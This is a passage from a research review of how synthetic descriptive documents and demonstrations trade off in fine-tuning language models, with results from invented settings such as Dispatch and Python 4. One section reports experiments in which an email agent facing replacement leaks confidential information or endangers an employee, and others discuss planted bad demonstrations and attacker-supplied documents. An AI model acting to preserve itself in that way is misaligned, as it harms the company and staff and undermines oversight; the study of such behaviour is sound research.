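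The team tested what the models could state by asking open questions such as "What are three important values?" and scoring how well each point in the answer matched the list. Models trained on documents did much better on this test than models trained on chat data. The team's early document-trained models could recall the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

To test what the models did, the team used four situations unlike the training chats:

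- a therapy role-play in which a client pushes the model to agree with his delusions
- tasks that reward the model for breaking a constraint
- an office simulation in which the model's goals or independence come under threat
- five-turn conversations in which another model tries to provoke a violation of a particular trait

Chat data improved the results on all four, some mildly and others substantially. Documents improved most of them, and often added to the benefit of the chat data. The team's account doesn't give the size of either dataset, so it shows which kind of data did better at the doses used, but not how much of one kind would match a given amount of the other.

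Still, together with the confession rates, it shows that how many demonstrations a description is worth depends heavily on how the effect is measured. One description could be worth several demonstrations if a researcher measures whether a model can say what Tessel is like, but it may be worth a small fraction of one if the measure is how the model answers a question about steel tariffs. An experimenter who used a questionnaire about values as a quick substitute for conversations would greatly overestimate the effect of documents.

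Demonstrations also have a weakness: a model learns their incidental habits. The DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and wrote examples that each looked sensible. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" In another dataset, many replies opened by agreeing or disagreeing with the user's premise. Filtering out those examples cut the habit from 52% to 41% of the model's replies, with no clear change in how often the model endorsed delusions. The team thinks documents can teach the substance of good replies while passing on fewer incidental habits.

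Documents were harder to get working. The team spent many weeks of staff time without a good result, and often found that document training damaged the model's other abilities. They suspect that starting from a pretrained model, before any chat training, helped. A low measured value for descriptions may therefore partly reflect poor documents or training methods.

### One instruction against a hundred worked examples

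*Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations, but for a different kind of learning. It tests whether a model can learn to carry out a procedure from its definition alone. One task uses short made-up programs with nonsense names, such as "Blaankle", which doubles a number and takes the absolute value. The description is the program's code, and a demonstration is a worked problem that applies the program to a particular number.

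Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw 100 programs, each with its code and 30 worked examples, so that it could learn how code relates to results. In the second, it saw only the code of 100 new programs. In each test question, the model had to give the result of one of the new programs on some input, given the program's name but not its code. Qwen3-14B got 37% of these right, up from zero. Either stage alone produced little or no improvement.

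For comparison, Cook and colleagues put the model through the same first stage and then trained it on worked examples of a new program instead of its code. One piece of code worked as well as or better than up to 100 worked examples. At 100 examples, the exchange rate is 0.01 descriptions per demonstration, which reverses the usual expectation that a description is worth less than a demonstration.

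The first stage, however, used 3,000 worked examples. If the code of each new program saves 100 examples, it takes 30 new programs to make up for that. Without the first stage, the code had so little effect that it may not be possible to calculate how many examples it replaces. Cook and colleagues found a partial alternative to the two-stage method in Llama-3.1-8B. They put all the training data into a single stage and repeated the code of the new programs under varied prompts. With enough repetition, accuracy approached that of the two-stage method. The number of examples a description can replace therefore depends on what else the model has trained on, as well as on the description itself.

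They also tried combining the two kinds of data, using GPT-4o and three invented ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. The worked examples deliberately included some shifts far more often than others. A model trained on those examples did worse on the rare shifts, while a model trained on the cipher's code performed more evenly. Training on both gave the best results. This fits the idea that a description can specify what demonstrations leave unclear, but the gain from combining them may not exceed the sum of the separate gains.

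The figure of 100 probably doesn't carry over to a disposition such as favoring Veldania. Code specifies a procedure completely, whereas a hundred worked examples may fit several different programs. A description such as "leans slightly toward Veldania" is much less specific than code. Cook and colleagues also found that models learned less from descriptions in ordinary language than from code, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

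The two also differ in what the model has to learn. Before training, it can't compute a Blaankle at all. It can already write an answer that favors one country, but it doesn't tend to do so unless asked. A question about a Blaankle at least includes the name of the procedure to use.

For dispositions, the equivalent of the first stage would be training on documents that describe the habits of many other assistants, paired with transcripts that show those habits. A model trained this way might learn much more from its documents about Tessel. If a developer's ordinary training data already contained enough such pairs, an attacker would benefit without having to supply them.

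## Experiments that vary the amounts of both

In 2023, Meinke and Evans tested descriptions that conflicted with the pattern in demonstrations. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on chats in which the assistant refused medical questions but helped with broken objects. They added statements, each in 200 phrasings, that the assistant should give advice about certain body parts missing from the chats. Such statements shifted the odds in the intended direction by a factor of about 1.8, enough to raise a 1% chance of advice to just under 2% (Meinke and Evans put it at 3%). A second task combined teacher profiles that had a strong pattern, such as 80% men in European countries, with descriptions of nearly all teachers in one country missing from the profiles as women. The descriptions again had an effect, but a smaller one than the demonstrations. Their effect showed no clear trend with model size.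 It grew only a little across GPT-3 models from 0.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, and it was larger in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 than in the 13-billion one.

Meinke and Evans did not vary the amounts. Most later studies, including that of Sheshadri and colleagues, also use one dose of each kind. *Behavioral Couplings*, for example, used 1,000 documents and 1,000 demonstrations. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Le Scao and Rush (2021) expressed the benefit of a prompt as an amount of fine-tuning data, but a prompt isn't training data. As of early December 2026, Baines and colleagues have come closest to full dose curves for both. They tested up to four amounts of documents on each model and combined each amount with several sets of demonstrations.

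### The Dispatch experiment

The experiment is set in an invented world called Dispatch, where AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. A clerk can have either of two motives. Under *Coin*, it picks the crew with the lowest total price. Under *Charter*, it follows a rulebook that has no rules about price. A crew qualifies under the rulebook if it has enough skill for the voyage, has made fewer than three voyages that week, and holds any specialty the voyage needs. The clerk then picks the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, using three further rules to break ties.

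Baines and colleagues trained each model in three stages:

1. Midtraining on documents about clerks with one of the two motives, mixed with an equal amount of general text. Control models had the same total number of tokens, all of them general text.
2. Fine-tuning on about 100 million tokens of ordinary chat data.
3. Fine-tuning on 8,192 demonstrations in which the assistant assigns crews.

Most of these demonstrations are ambiguous because either motive would explain the assistant's choice. In one, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days, with a specialty in tide timing. Five crews bid. Kest has a skill of 5 and the others have 2 or 3, so only Kest qualifies under the Charter. Kest is also the cheapest, at 405 coins against 510 for the next crew. The assistant's reply is one line that gives the voyage to Kest.

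To make some demonstrations decisive, Baines and colleagues changed the prices so that the two motives called for different crews. They compared four versions of the third stage: one with only ambiguous demonstrations, one with 2% (164) favoring the Charter and the rest ambiguous, one with 2% favoring Coin and the rest ambiguous, and one with all 8,192 favoring the Charter. They tested each model on 3,000 assignments where the two motives called for different crews. The crew the Charter required cost, on average, about one and a half times as much as the cheapest crew.

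Document doses are given in "presented tokens", which count a document again each time the model trains on it and exclude the general text. Every document appeared four times, so a dose of 50 million presented tokens is 12.5 million tokens of distinct text, or about 12,500 documents.

The models were three sizes of Gemma 3, Google's open model family, and GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of Charter choices after training on Charter documents and ambiguous demonstrations, with the matching control's percentage in brackets.

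| Presented tokens of Charter documents | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18 (21) | | |
| 5 million | 39 (29) | 48 (40) | |
| 19–20 million | 49 (18) | 46 (32) | 84 (53) |
| 50 million | 65 (22) | 62 (26) | |
| 190 million | | 75 (43) | 90 (37) |
| 1 billion | | | 89 (no control) |

The 20-million-token GLM models come from an earlier version of the training recipe, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

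One million tokens of documents had no visible effect on the 12B model, but each larger dose had a greater effect than the one before. In GLM, the effect had leveled off by 190 million tokens, and another 810 million made no difference. The smallest Gemma, with 4 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew about 10% of the time regardless of how many documents it had trained on.

### Matching documents to demonstrations

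The results of Baines and colleagues can be used to estimate how many document tokens have the same effect as one demonstration, though they did not calculate this themselves. With 50 million tokens of Charter documents and only ambiguous demonstrations, Gemma 3 12B made the Charter choice 65% of the time. The matching control, which had no documents but 164 Charter demonstrations among its 8,192, also made it 65% of the time. A control with no documents and only ambiguous demonstrations made it 22% of the time. At this level of effect, 50 million presented tokens of documents match 164 demonstrations, or about 305,000 tokens per demonstration.

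This is better evidence than AuditBench's ratio of 40,000 documents to 3,000 transcripts, because either of AuditBench's doses could have been far larger than necessary. Here, neither curve had leveled off. Going from 19 million to 50 million tokens of documents raised the Charter rate by 16 points, and going from 164 to 8,192 Charter demonstrations raised the control's rate to 98%.

The same comparison is possible for the other models, and for Coin.

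| Model and motive | Presented tokens of documents | Rate with documents | Rate with 164 demonstrations | Presented tokens per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Charter | 50 million | 65% | 65% | about 305,000 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Coin | 50 million | 81% | 87% | more than 305,000 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Charter | 190 million | 75% | 85% | more than 1.16 million |
| Gemma 3 27B, Coin | 190 million | 84% | 86% | slightly more than 1.16 million |
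| GLM-4.5-Air, Charter (earlier recipe) | 20 million | 84% | 86% | slightly more than 122,000 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Charter | 190 million | 90% | 77% | less than 1.16 million |
| GLM-4.5-Air, Coin | 190 million | 92% | 92% | about 1.16 million |

Each document had about 1,000 tokens and appeared four times, so these rates range from about 30 documents per demonstration to more than 290. They don't rise or fall steadily with model size. In the 27B Gemma, even the largest dose of Charter documents didn't match the effect of 164 demonstrations, while about a tenth of that dose nearly matched it in GLM.

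The GLM figure of 77% needs correcting because 11% of that control's answers were unreadable. Among readable answers, the rates were 91% with documents and 87% with demonstrations, a smaller gap than in the uncorrected figures.

No dose of Charter documents took any model above 90% without decisive demonstrations, but a full set of Charter demonstrations took every control to at least 95%. There may be no exchange rate between documents and demonstrations at that level, because no number of documents would be enough.

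The rate at smaller effects is also unknown, because Baines and colleagues tested no number of Charter demonstrations between 0 and 164. Reaching 39% took 5 million tokens of documents. If 20 demonstrations would have taken the 12B control that far, the rate would be 250,000 tokens per demonstration, and if 80 were needed, it would be 62,500.

### One result in four units

The 12B result looks very different depending on how one counts. A demonstration ran from 300 to 1,200 tokens, but the assistant's reply made up only about 2% of it, and the model trained to predict only the reply. Baines and colleagues give three different totals for a set of 164 demonstrations: 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens. The first would mean 274 tokens each, which is below their own stated minimum. The other two roughly agree if the larger one counts both of the passes that the model made through the demonstrations.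 Taking 80,000 as the total gives these rates:

| Unit | Documents | Demonstrations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | about 12,500 | 164 | 76 |
| Tokens, counted once | 12.5 million | about 80,000 | about 160 |
| Tokens, counted on every pass | 50 million | about 160,000 | about 310 |
| Loss-bearing tokens, counted once | 12.5 million | about 1,600 | about 7,800 |

The 76 matters for planting texts and the 310 for computing costs. The 305,000 figure divides tokens, counted on every pass, by items, counted once. Because it mixes units, it is easy to calculate from the published results but also easy to misuse.

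### How far to trust these rates

Almost every figure comes from a single training run. With 3,000 test assignments, chance in the test accounts for only about two percentage points, but repeating the training can produce larger differences. The four 12B controls give some idea of how large. They differed only in how much general text they had trained on, yet they made the Charter choice between 18% and 29% of the time with ambiguous demonstrations, and between 65% and 73% with 164 Charter demonstrations. The average of the second range is 70%. If the documents' effect kept growing as it did between 19 million and 50 million tokens, reaching 70% would take about 68 million tokens, or 410,000 per demonstration instead of 305,000. The rate is probably right to within a factor of two or so for this model and recipe, but it varies much more between models.

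A bigger limitation is that all these models also trained on ambiguous demonstrations, whereas the exchange rate requires comparing documents alone with demonstrations alone. Before the third stage, the 12B model with 50 million tokens of Charter documents made the Charter choice 38% of the time and the Coin choice 17%. Its control made them 7% and 3% of the time, mainly because 79% of its answers were unreadable. The ratio of Charter to Coin choices was about the same in both models. The documents seem to have helped the model give readable answers, but their effect on its preference appeared only after the ambiguous demonstrations.

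The ambiguous demonstrations may also have increased the effect of the 164 decisive ones. If only the Charter explains those 164, and either motive explains the other 8,028, then the Charter is the only motive that explains all 8,192. A model that tends to learn a single rule to fit all its training data would be likely to learn that one. Without the ambiguous demonstrations, the same 164 might have had much less effect, and the documents would then have looked more valuable by comparison.

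Order matters too. The documents came first, and their effect had to survive 100 million tokens of chat data, while the demonstrations came last.

### When demonstrations contradict the documents

Baines and colleagues also tested documents and demonstrations that conflicted, and the demonstrations had much more influence. After training on 190 million tokens of Charter documents, GLM made the Charter choice 90% of the time when all 8,192 demonstrations were ambiguous, but only 13% of the time when 164 of them favored Coin. The control with the same demonstrations made the Charter choice 5% of the time, so the documents still had a small effect. The 12B Gemma made the Charter choice 9% of the time after training on 50 million tokens of documents, compared with 8% for its control.

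These results imply a separate exchange rate, the number of documents needed to cancel one contrary demonstration. GLM's control made the Charter choice 37% of the time with only ambiguous demonstrations, so documents that fully canceled the 164 Coin demonstrations would bring the model back to 37%. A billion presented tokens brought it to only 17%. Canceling one contrary demonstration therefore takes more than 6 million tokens, or over 1,000 documents. When both kinds of data favored the Charter, the exchange rate for the same model was less than 1.16 million tokens per demonstration. A developer who used that lower rate to decide how many documents would protect a model against bad demonstrations would use far too few.

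More of the Coin documents' effect survived the Charter demonstrations in GLM. With 164 demonstrations, the rate of Coin choices fell from 92% to 46%. Baines and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the model's preference, but their full results show that it chose the Charter 38% of the time, so it still slightly preferred Coin. In the two smaller models, the Coin documents did not offset the demonstrations in this way.

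Conflicting demonstrations did not remove what GLM had learned about the Charter. The versions with and without the 164 Coin demonstrations did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter's rules, and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. Here too, the models' answers were a poor guide to their behavior.

Documents did better against contrary demonstrations in another experiment, in which the same team reproduced work by Li and colleagues on Model Spec Midtraining. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the roughly 10,000 demonstrations of good behavior with bad ones and measured how often Qwen2.5-32B behaved harmfully in simulated tasks.

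| Share of bad demonstrations | Harmful behavior without documents | Harmful behavior with documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% (about 200) | 65% | 31% |
| 20% (about 2,000) | | 67% |

Without the documents, 200 bad demonstrations were enough to produce harmful behavior 65% of the time. With the documents, reaching that rate took many more than 200, but no more than about 2,000. The documents therefore offset at least a few hundred bad demonstrations, if the rate rose roughly steadily between those two doses. In Dispatch, the documents did not offset even 164. This is likely in part because the remaining demonstrations supported the documents in this experiment but were neutral in Dispatch.

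### Worked examples inside the documents

About half of the Dispatch documents contained worked examples, in which a clerk applies the rules to a particular set of crews and picks one, so they were partly demonstrations.

To find out how much the examples mattered, Baines and colleagues trained another 12B model on 50 million presented tokens of Charter documents without them, replacing the documents that had examples with the same number of tokens of what they call qualitative description. After ambiguous demonstrations, the results were:

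| Documents | Charter choices |
|---|---|
| Half with worked examples | 65% |
| Qualitative descriptions only | 37% |
| None (control) | 22% |

Removing the examples cut the documents' effect from 43 points to 15. In the dose table, 5 million tokens of mixed documents were enough to reach 39%, about the same result as 50 million tokens of description alone. Description alone therefore took about ten times as many tokens, or about seven times as many if each result is measured from its own control.

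The rate of 305,000 tokens per demonstration therefore understates how much text one would need with descriptions alone. Multiplying it by seven to ten gives 2 to 3 million presented tokens, or roughly 500 to 750 documents, for each demonstration. This is only a guess, because it assumes that the ratio is the same at 65% as at 37%, and descriptions alone might never reach 65%.

Even the qualitative documents contain small examples. The published sample, a company memo about one of the tie-breaking rules, describes two crews, *Nettlewave* and *Pinewake*, with equal records on the first two tests. The memo says a clerk can't skip ahead to the next test, because Nettlewave has deferred three voyages that quarter and Pinewake only one. The memo never formally assigns a voyage, but a reader can easily see which crew should get it. The model that reviewed the documents had instructions to allow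 short illustrations like this. Removing them might have reduced the effect further.

Leaving out the worked examples made almost no difference for Coin, which accounted for 79% of choices without them and 81% with them. This may be because Coin is so simple. Adding up prices and choosing the lowest total needs little explanation, while the Charter has seven tests that a clerk must apply in the right order. If so, the examples mostly taught the model how to follow the Charter, and only partly that it should. A mild political lean, such as Tessel's toward Veldania, is closer to Coin in simplicity, so descriptions of it might lose less without examples. However, the Coin model began at 69%, which left less room for any documents to show an effect.

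### A second grid, for an invented programming language

In Dispatch, models that had not yet trained on any demonstrations often gave unreadable answers or picked a crew that neither motive called for. A second experiment by Baines and colleagues gives a clearer comparison between documents alone and demonstrations alone. They invented Python 4, a version of the programming language Python with several odd rules. Four of these rules appeared in both the documents and the demonstrations: every line ends in two semicolons, a function returns its result through a special parameter, the programmer reserves memory by hand, and list positions start at one instead of zero.

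The table shows how often models followed these four rules when writing Python 4. The smaller set of demonstrations had 230 programs, and the larger had 922.

| Model | Documents alone | 230 demonstrations alone | 922 demonstrations alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 17% (40 million tokens) | 80% | 64% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% (56 million) | 74% | 71% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 49% (40 million), 76% (200 million) | 80% | 77% |

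In GLM, 200 million presented tokens of documents had almost the same effect as 230 demonstrations. That is about 870,000 tokens, or some 175 documents, per demonstration. This ratio is a minimum, because the models did no better with 922 demonstrations than with 230, so far fewer than 230 might have been enough to reach 76%.

Reassuringly, this lies within the range from Dispatch, in a setting without ambiguous demonstrations. However, it is an average over four rules, and the results differ greatly between them. In GLM, documents alone produced the two semicolons 97% of the time, and demonstrations produced them every time. For reserving memory, the 200 million tokens of documents reached 31%, while 230 demonstrations reached 18% and 922 reached 9%. No tested number of demonstrations matched the documents on that rule. In the 12B Gemma, documents alone almost never produced the semicolons,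 while 230 demonstrations always did. A single exchange rate for "Python 4" would therefore be wrong for most of its rules.

### A value that documents taught better

The results so far suggest that one demonstration has as much effect as dozens or hundreds of documents, but a study of compassion for animals found that documents had more effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B either on documents that associated helpful AI systems with concern for animals or on question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant gives a compassionate reply. They then asked each model 26 questions about animal welfare, and another model judged the answers. The model trained on documents scored 77%, and the one trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40%.

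The numbers of documents and question-and-answer pairs were similar. Brazilek and Tidmarsh give figures between 2,200 and 3,000 for the documents, and their token counts imply about 2,600 pairs. Since that many pairs did not reach 77%, the exchange rate at that level is at most about one document per demonstration. Documents compare much less favorably in loss-bearing tokens. They had 5.12 million against 0.19 million for the pairs, a ratio of 27 to 1, though this is still far below the 7,800 to 1 from Dispatch.

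Several differences could explain this. Both the documents and the answers to the test questions discuss animal welfare at length, whereas in Dispatch a model had to turn a document about the Charter into the name of one crew. The animal study also had no second motive for the demonstrations to favor.

Later training may matter most. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the documents' advantage disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. Training on the Dispatch documents was followed by a much larger stage of this kind before anyone measured their effect. The exchange rate can therefore depend on when it is measured, even for the same documents and demonstrations.

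## Experiments that combine descriptions with demonstrations

The exchange rates so far come from treating descriptions and demonstrations as substitutes. Li and colleagues combine them in a method they call *model spec midtraining*. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Li and colleagues first train a model on many synthetic documents that discuss its spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the behavior. They hoped the documents would resolve ambiguities in the demonstrations.

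### The same demonstrations after different documents

Their simplest test uses the cheese chats from the first section. They wrote two specs that explain a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One attributes it to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small base model from Meta, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats.

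The two copies then differed on topics the chats never mentioned. The first preferred cheaper art, transportation and fashion, and the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Li and colleagues repeated the training four times, so these differences are unlikely to be a fluke of one run. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed the traits less strongly than models trained on both.

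So documents can affect what a model learns from ambiguous demonstrations. This doesn't quite show superadditivity, because documents about American values could make a model more pro-American even without the cheese chats. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six open models, as closely as the published materials allowed. For each trait, they subtracted the gains from the documents alone and the cheese chats alone from the gain from the mixture. If the effects simply add, the result should be zero.

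The interaction was above zero in nine of twelve cases, and clearly so in six. It averaged about 6 percentage points but varied a lot. For Nemo, a model from the French company Mistral, it was 20 points for affordability and 1 point for pro-American views. For Llama, it was 16 points for pro-American views and −4 for affordability. In three models, the cheese chats made the copies trained on the American documents less pro-American. The interaction was still above zero because the chats reduced pro-American views even more in copies that hadn't trained on the documents. Each case rests on one training run. But if noise between runs explained all the results, clearly negative interactions should be about as common as clearly positive ones, and no interaction was clearly negative.

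### An agent that faces replacement

The second test is closer to what developers worry about. The model works as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with tools, in this case a company's email. It reads in the messages that the company may replace it, and it has a chance to prevent this by leaking confidential information or endangering an employee. Researchers call such behavior *agentic misalignment*.

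Li and colleagues wrote a spec explaining how fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends may not justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user in which the assistant acted in line with the spec. In one version, the assistant also wrote out its reasoning. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

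| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the combined result. That fits Qwen2.5, but in Qwen3 demonstrations alone achieved most of the reduction. Baines and colleagues retested the released models and found an even smaller gap in Qwen3, where they measured 14% for demonstrations alone and 11% for the combination. In Qwen2.5 they measured 48% and 3%.

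Whether the Qwen2.5 result is superadditive depends on what the documents do alone. Demonstrations alone cut the rate by 20 points and the mixture cut it by 63. Under plain addition, the mixture is superadditive if the documents alone cut the rate by less than the remaining 43 points, leaving it above 25%. The threshold is about 11% for additivity in log-odds and 7% for Bliss's rule. A rate that doesn't come close to 5% is almost certainly above 7% and probably above 11%, so there is a good case for an interaction in this model under at least two of the three rules.

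The two tests also used the documents at different stages of training. In a forum discussion of the method, Li and colleagues explain that for the cheese test they trained base models on the documents, as they normally do. For the email test they started from chat-tuned models, because they wanted to know whether the method would reduce harmful behavior in finished models.

Other developers also report that the two kinds of data work well together. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution, of good transcripts and of reinforcement learning (training by reward) all stacked. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the source of the Gemini experiments covered earlier, reports that documents often stacked with chat data. But "stacked" could just mean that the benefits added up, as they would if the methods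 didn't interact.

### How many demonstrations the documents replaced

Li and colleagues then kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. The combination did better than demonstrations alone at every number tested. In Qwen2.5, it got comparable results with about 40 times fewer demonstrations. In Qwen3, it needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations had no written reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did.

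A saving of this kind can be turned into an effective sample size, the number of extra demonstrations that would match the benefit of the documents. If *n* demonstrations with the documents do as well as 40*n* without them, then

ESS = 40*n* − *n* = 39*n*.

Both numbers must lie within the range that Li and colleagues tested, so *n* is at least 1,250 and at most 2,000 (because 40 × 2,000 = 80,000). The documents are therefore worth between 48,750 and 78,000 demonstrations. Dividing 41 million tokens by these two figures gives 841 and 526 tokens per demonstration.

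| Model and demonstrations | Saving | Demonstrations the documents are worth | Tokens of documents per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40-fold | 49,000–78,000 | 530–840 |
| Qwen3-32B, no written reasoning | 60-fold | 74,000–79,000 | 520–560 |
| Qwen3-32B, written reasoning | 10-fold | 11,000–72,000 | 570–3,600 |

At the Qwen2.5 rate, a single document of 1,000 tokens is worth more than one demonstration.

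These figures are rough because the savings are approximate, the calculation assumes that they stay the same across the range, and the curves come from one training run. In Qwen3, demonstrations with written reasoning eventually caught up, and both versions approached zero harmful behavior. When both are near zero, the test can no longer show a difference, so an effective sample size means little. Li and colleagues suggest that the method might not keep its advantage in models that get a lot of reasoning training.

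These numbers also differ in kind from an exchange rate because they measure what documents add to training on at least 1,250 demonstrations. Used alone, the same documents might substitute for far fewer demonstrations.

### Interaction in the Dispatch results

Baines and colleagues ran a more direct test in Dispatch, the world of AI clerks who assign voyages. Every model's training data included ambiguous demonstrations, along with decisive descriptions, decisive demonstrations, both, or neither. Gemma 3 12B made the Charter choice 22% of the time with neither, 65% with either 50 million presented tokens of Charter documents or 164 Charter demonstrations, and 88% with both.

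The version of the documents without worked examples provides a second test. Training on those documents gave a rate of 37% alone and 80% with the 164 demonstrations. The table compares the rates for both mixtures with the rates predicted by the rules from the theory section.

| | Documents with worked examples | Documents without them |
|---|---|---|
| Bliss independence | 84% | 72% |
| Additivity in log-odds | 92% | 79% |
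| Plain addition | 108% | 80% |
| Observed | 88% | 80% |

In the first column, plain addition predicts an impossible rate, and the 88% is superadditive under only one of the other two rules. In the second column, the mixture's rate is 8 points above Bliss's prediction and almost equal to the other two predictions.

A rule that adds doses gives yet another answer. The 50 million tokens alone have the same effect as 164 demonstrations, so under this rule the mixture should match 328 demonstrations. Baines and colleagues didn't test 328, but 164 gave 65% and 8,192 gave 98%. A straight line between those points, with the dose on a logarithmic scale and the effect in log-odds, puts 328 demonstrations at about 77%. The mixture reached 88%, which on the same line takes about 850 demonstrations. The documents therefore had the effect of around 680 demonstrations in the mixture, compared with 164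 on their own. Because the line is based on only two points, this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Noise between training runs is large enough to change some of these conclusions. Replacing the single matching control with the averages of the four 12B controls raises Bliss's predictions to 87% and 76%, which shrinks the mixtures' leads to 1 and 4 points.

Results from models other than the smallest Gemma don't strengthen the case for an interaction. In these models, eleven mixtures, each combining Charter documents with 164 Charter demonstrations, had a matching control. Five exceeded Bliss's prediction and six fell short. Several of the shortfalls were in models already above 90%, which had little room to improve.

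The oddest result comes from the smallest Gemma, the 4B model, on which documents had seemed to have no effect at any dose. It made the Charter choice 9% of the time with neither documents nor demonstrations, 12% with 50 million tokens of Charter documents, 11% with 164 Charter demonstrations, and 26% with both. Every rule predicts about 14 or 15% for the combination. All eight of the other 4B models that trained on 164 Charter demonstrations scored between 11% and 13%, so 26% stands out, but it comes from a single run.

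The Dispatch results come from single runs, so they support only limited conclusions. Mixing descriptions and demonstrations usually worked better than using either alone, by 23 points in the main 12B comparison, but there was no consistent interaction between them under any rule.

### A Python rule that models learned from the mixture

Python 4, the invented programming language, provides better evidence of superadditivity. The effect is hard to see in the average over the four demonstrated rules, because models trained on demonstrations alone followed some of them every time. It is clearer for the rule that a programmer must reserve memory by hand, which those models did not always follow. The table shows how often models followed this rule.

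| Model and presented tokens of documents | Documents alone | 230 demonstrations alone | Both | 922 demonstrations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, 40 million | 14% | 18% | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 56 million | 31% | 18% | 78% | 7% | 85% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200 million | 31% | 18% | 62% | 9% | 66% |

Models with neither kind of data never followed the rule, so plain addition predicts the sum of the two separate rates. For the 31B Gemma with 922 demonstrations, that is 38%, less than half of the 85% that Baines and colleagues measured. Bliss's rule predicts even less. (The log-odds rule can't make a prediction from a starting rate of zero.)

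Baines and colleagues tested each of the three models with two amounts of documents and two of demonstrations. In all twelve mixtures, the combined effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. The twelve results aren't independent, since some mixtures share the same documents or the same demonstrations, but they are far more consistent than anything in Dispatch.

One possible reason is that the programs don't explain the rule for reserving memory. In a published example, the programmer reserves 256 bytes for a piece of text but nothing for the counter in a loop. A model trained only on programs has to infer which values need memory and how much. The documents explain both, down to one byte for each character of text. All three models scored exactly 18% after training on 230 demonstrations alone, so they may have learned the same narrow version of the rule. Training on both documents and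 programs teaches a model when the rule applies and how to write it. The theory predicts this kind of complementarity when descriptions fill a gap in the demonstrations.

### Rules that no demonstration showed

The documents covered all seven Charter rules that can decide which crew gets a voyage. In the demonstrations, only five of these rules ever affected the choice. The other two were the limit on voyages per week and the tie-break that favors crews with more deferrals.

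After 8,192 Charter demonstrations, GLM and the 27B Gemma followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without documents. On the two undemonstrated rules, documents raised GLM's rate from 19% to 53% and the 27B Gemma's from 26% to 37%. More demonstrations of the same five rules would probably not raise GLM to 53% on the other two, since thousands had left it at 19%. If so, no number of those demonstrations would match the effect of the documents.

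Some of this gain came from worked examples in the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples for the two rules with plain description, the gain fell "by a factor of 0.73" in GLM and 0.35 in the 27B Gemma. If these figures are the share of the gain that remained, description alone produced a gain of about 25 points in GLM and 4 in Gemma. If they are the share lost, it produced about 9 and 7. Either way, description alone had some effect on behavior that no demonstration covered, but it didn't make the models reliable.

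The Python 4 documents described four more rules that the demonstration programs didn't use: a multiplication sign for whole tables of numbers, negative positions that remove an item from a list, capital letters for words such as AND, and underscores in large numbers. The table shows how often models followed these rules before and after fine-tuning on the demonstrations.

| Model and presented tokens of documents | Documents alone | With 230 demonstrations | With 922 demonstrations |
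|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, 40 million | 39% | 41% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 56 million | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200 million | 75% | 68% | 50% |

The larger set of demonstrations reduced the use of the undemonstrated rules in every model. In the 31B Gemma, use of the multiplication sign fell from 98% to 9%. For these rules, combining documents with demonstrations worked worse than using the documents alone. A model that trains on 922 Python 4 programs without a single capitalized AND may learn that Python 4 programs don't contain one, even though nothing in the demonstrations contradicted the documents.

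This doesn't necessarily contradict the Charter result, because the two comparisons use different baselines. The Charter figures compare models with and without documents after fine-tuning. By that comparison, the Python 4 documents helped too, since GLM followed the undemonstrated rules 50% of the time with documents and never without them. The Charter comparison can't show whether fine-tuning weakened what the documents taught.

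Erosion doesn't always occur. Baines and colleagues transferred the effect of the Python 4 documents to a reasoning version of the 31B Gemma, fine-tuned it on a few hundred programs, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded working code. Use of the undemonstrated rules rose during this training, although it leveled off near 20% while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%. The model had started with very low rates for both, so there was less room for a decline.

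In the same experiments, the models became better at solving problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules, but in almost all cases they solved them without using those rules. For example, they multiplied tables of numbers without the special sign. Improvement on such problems therefore doesn't show that a model is using the rules.

### 300,000 tokens per demonstration, or fewer than 1,000

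Matching one demonstration took about 305,000 presented tokens of documents in the 12B Dispatch model and between 500 and 850 in Li and colleagues' Qwen2.5 test, a difference of several hundredfold.

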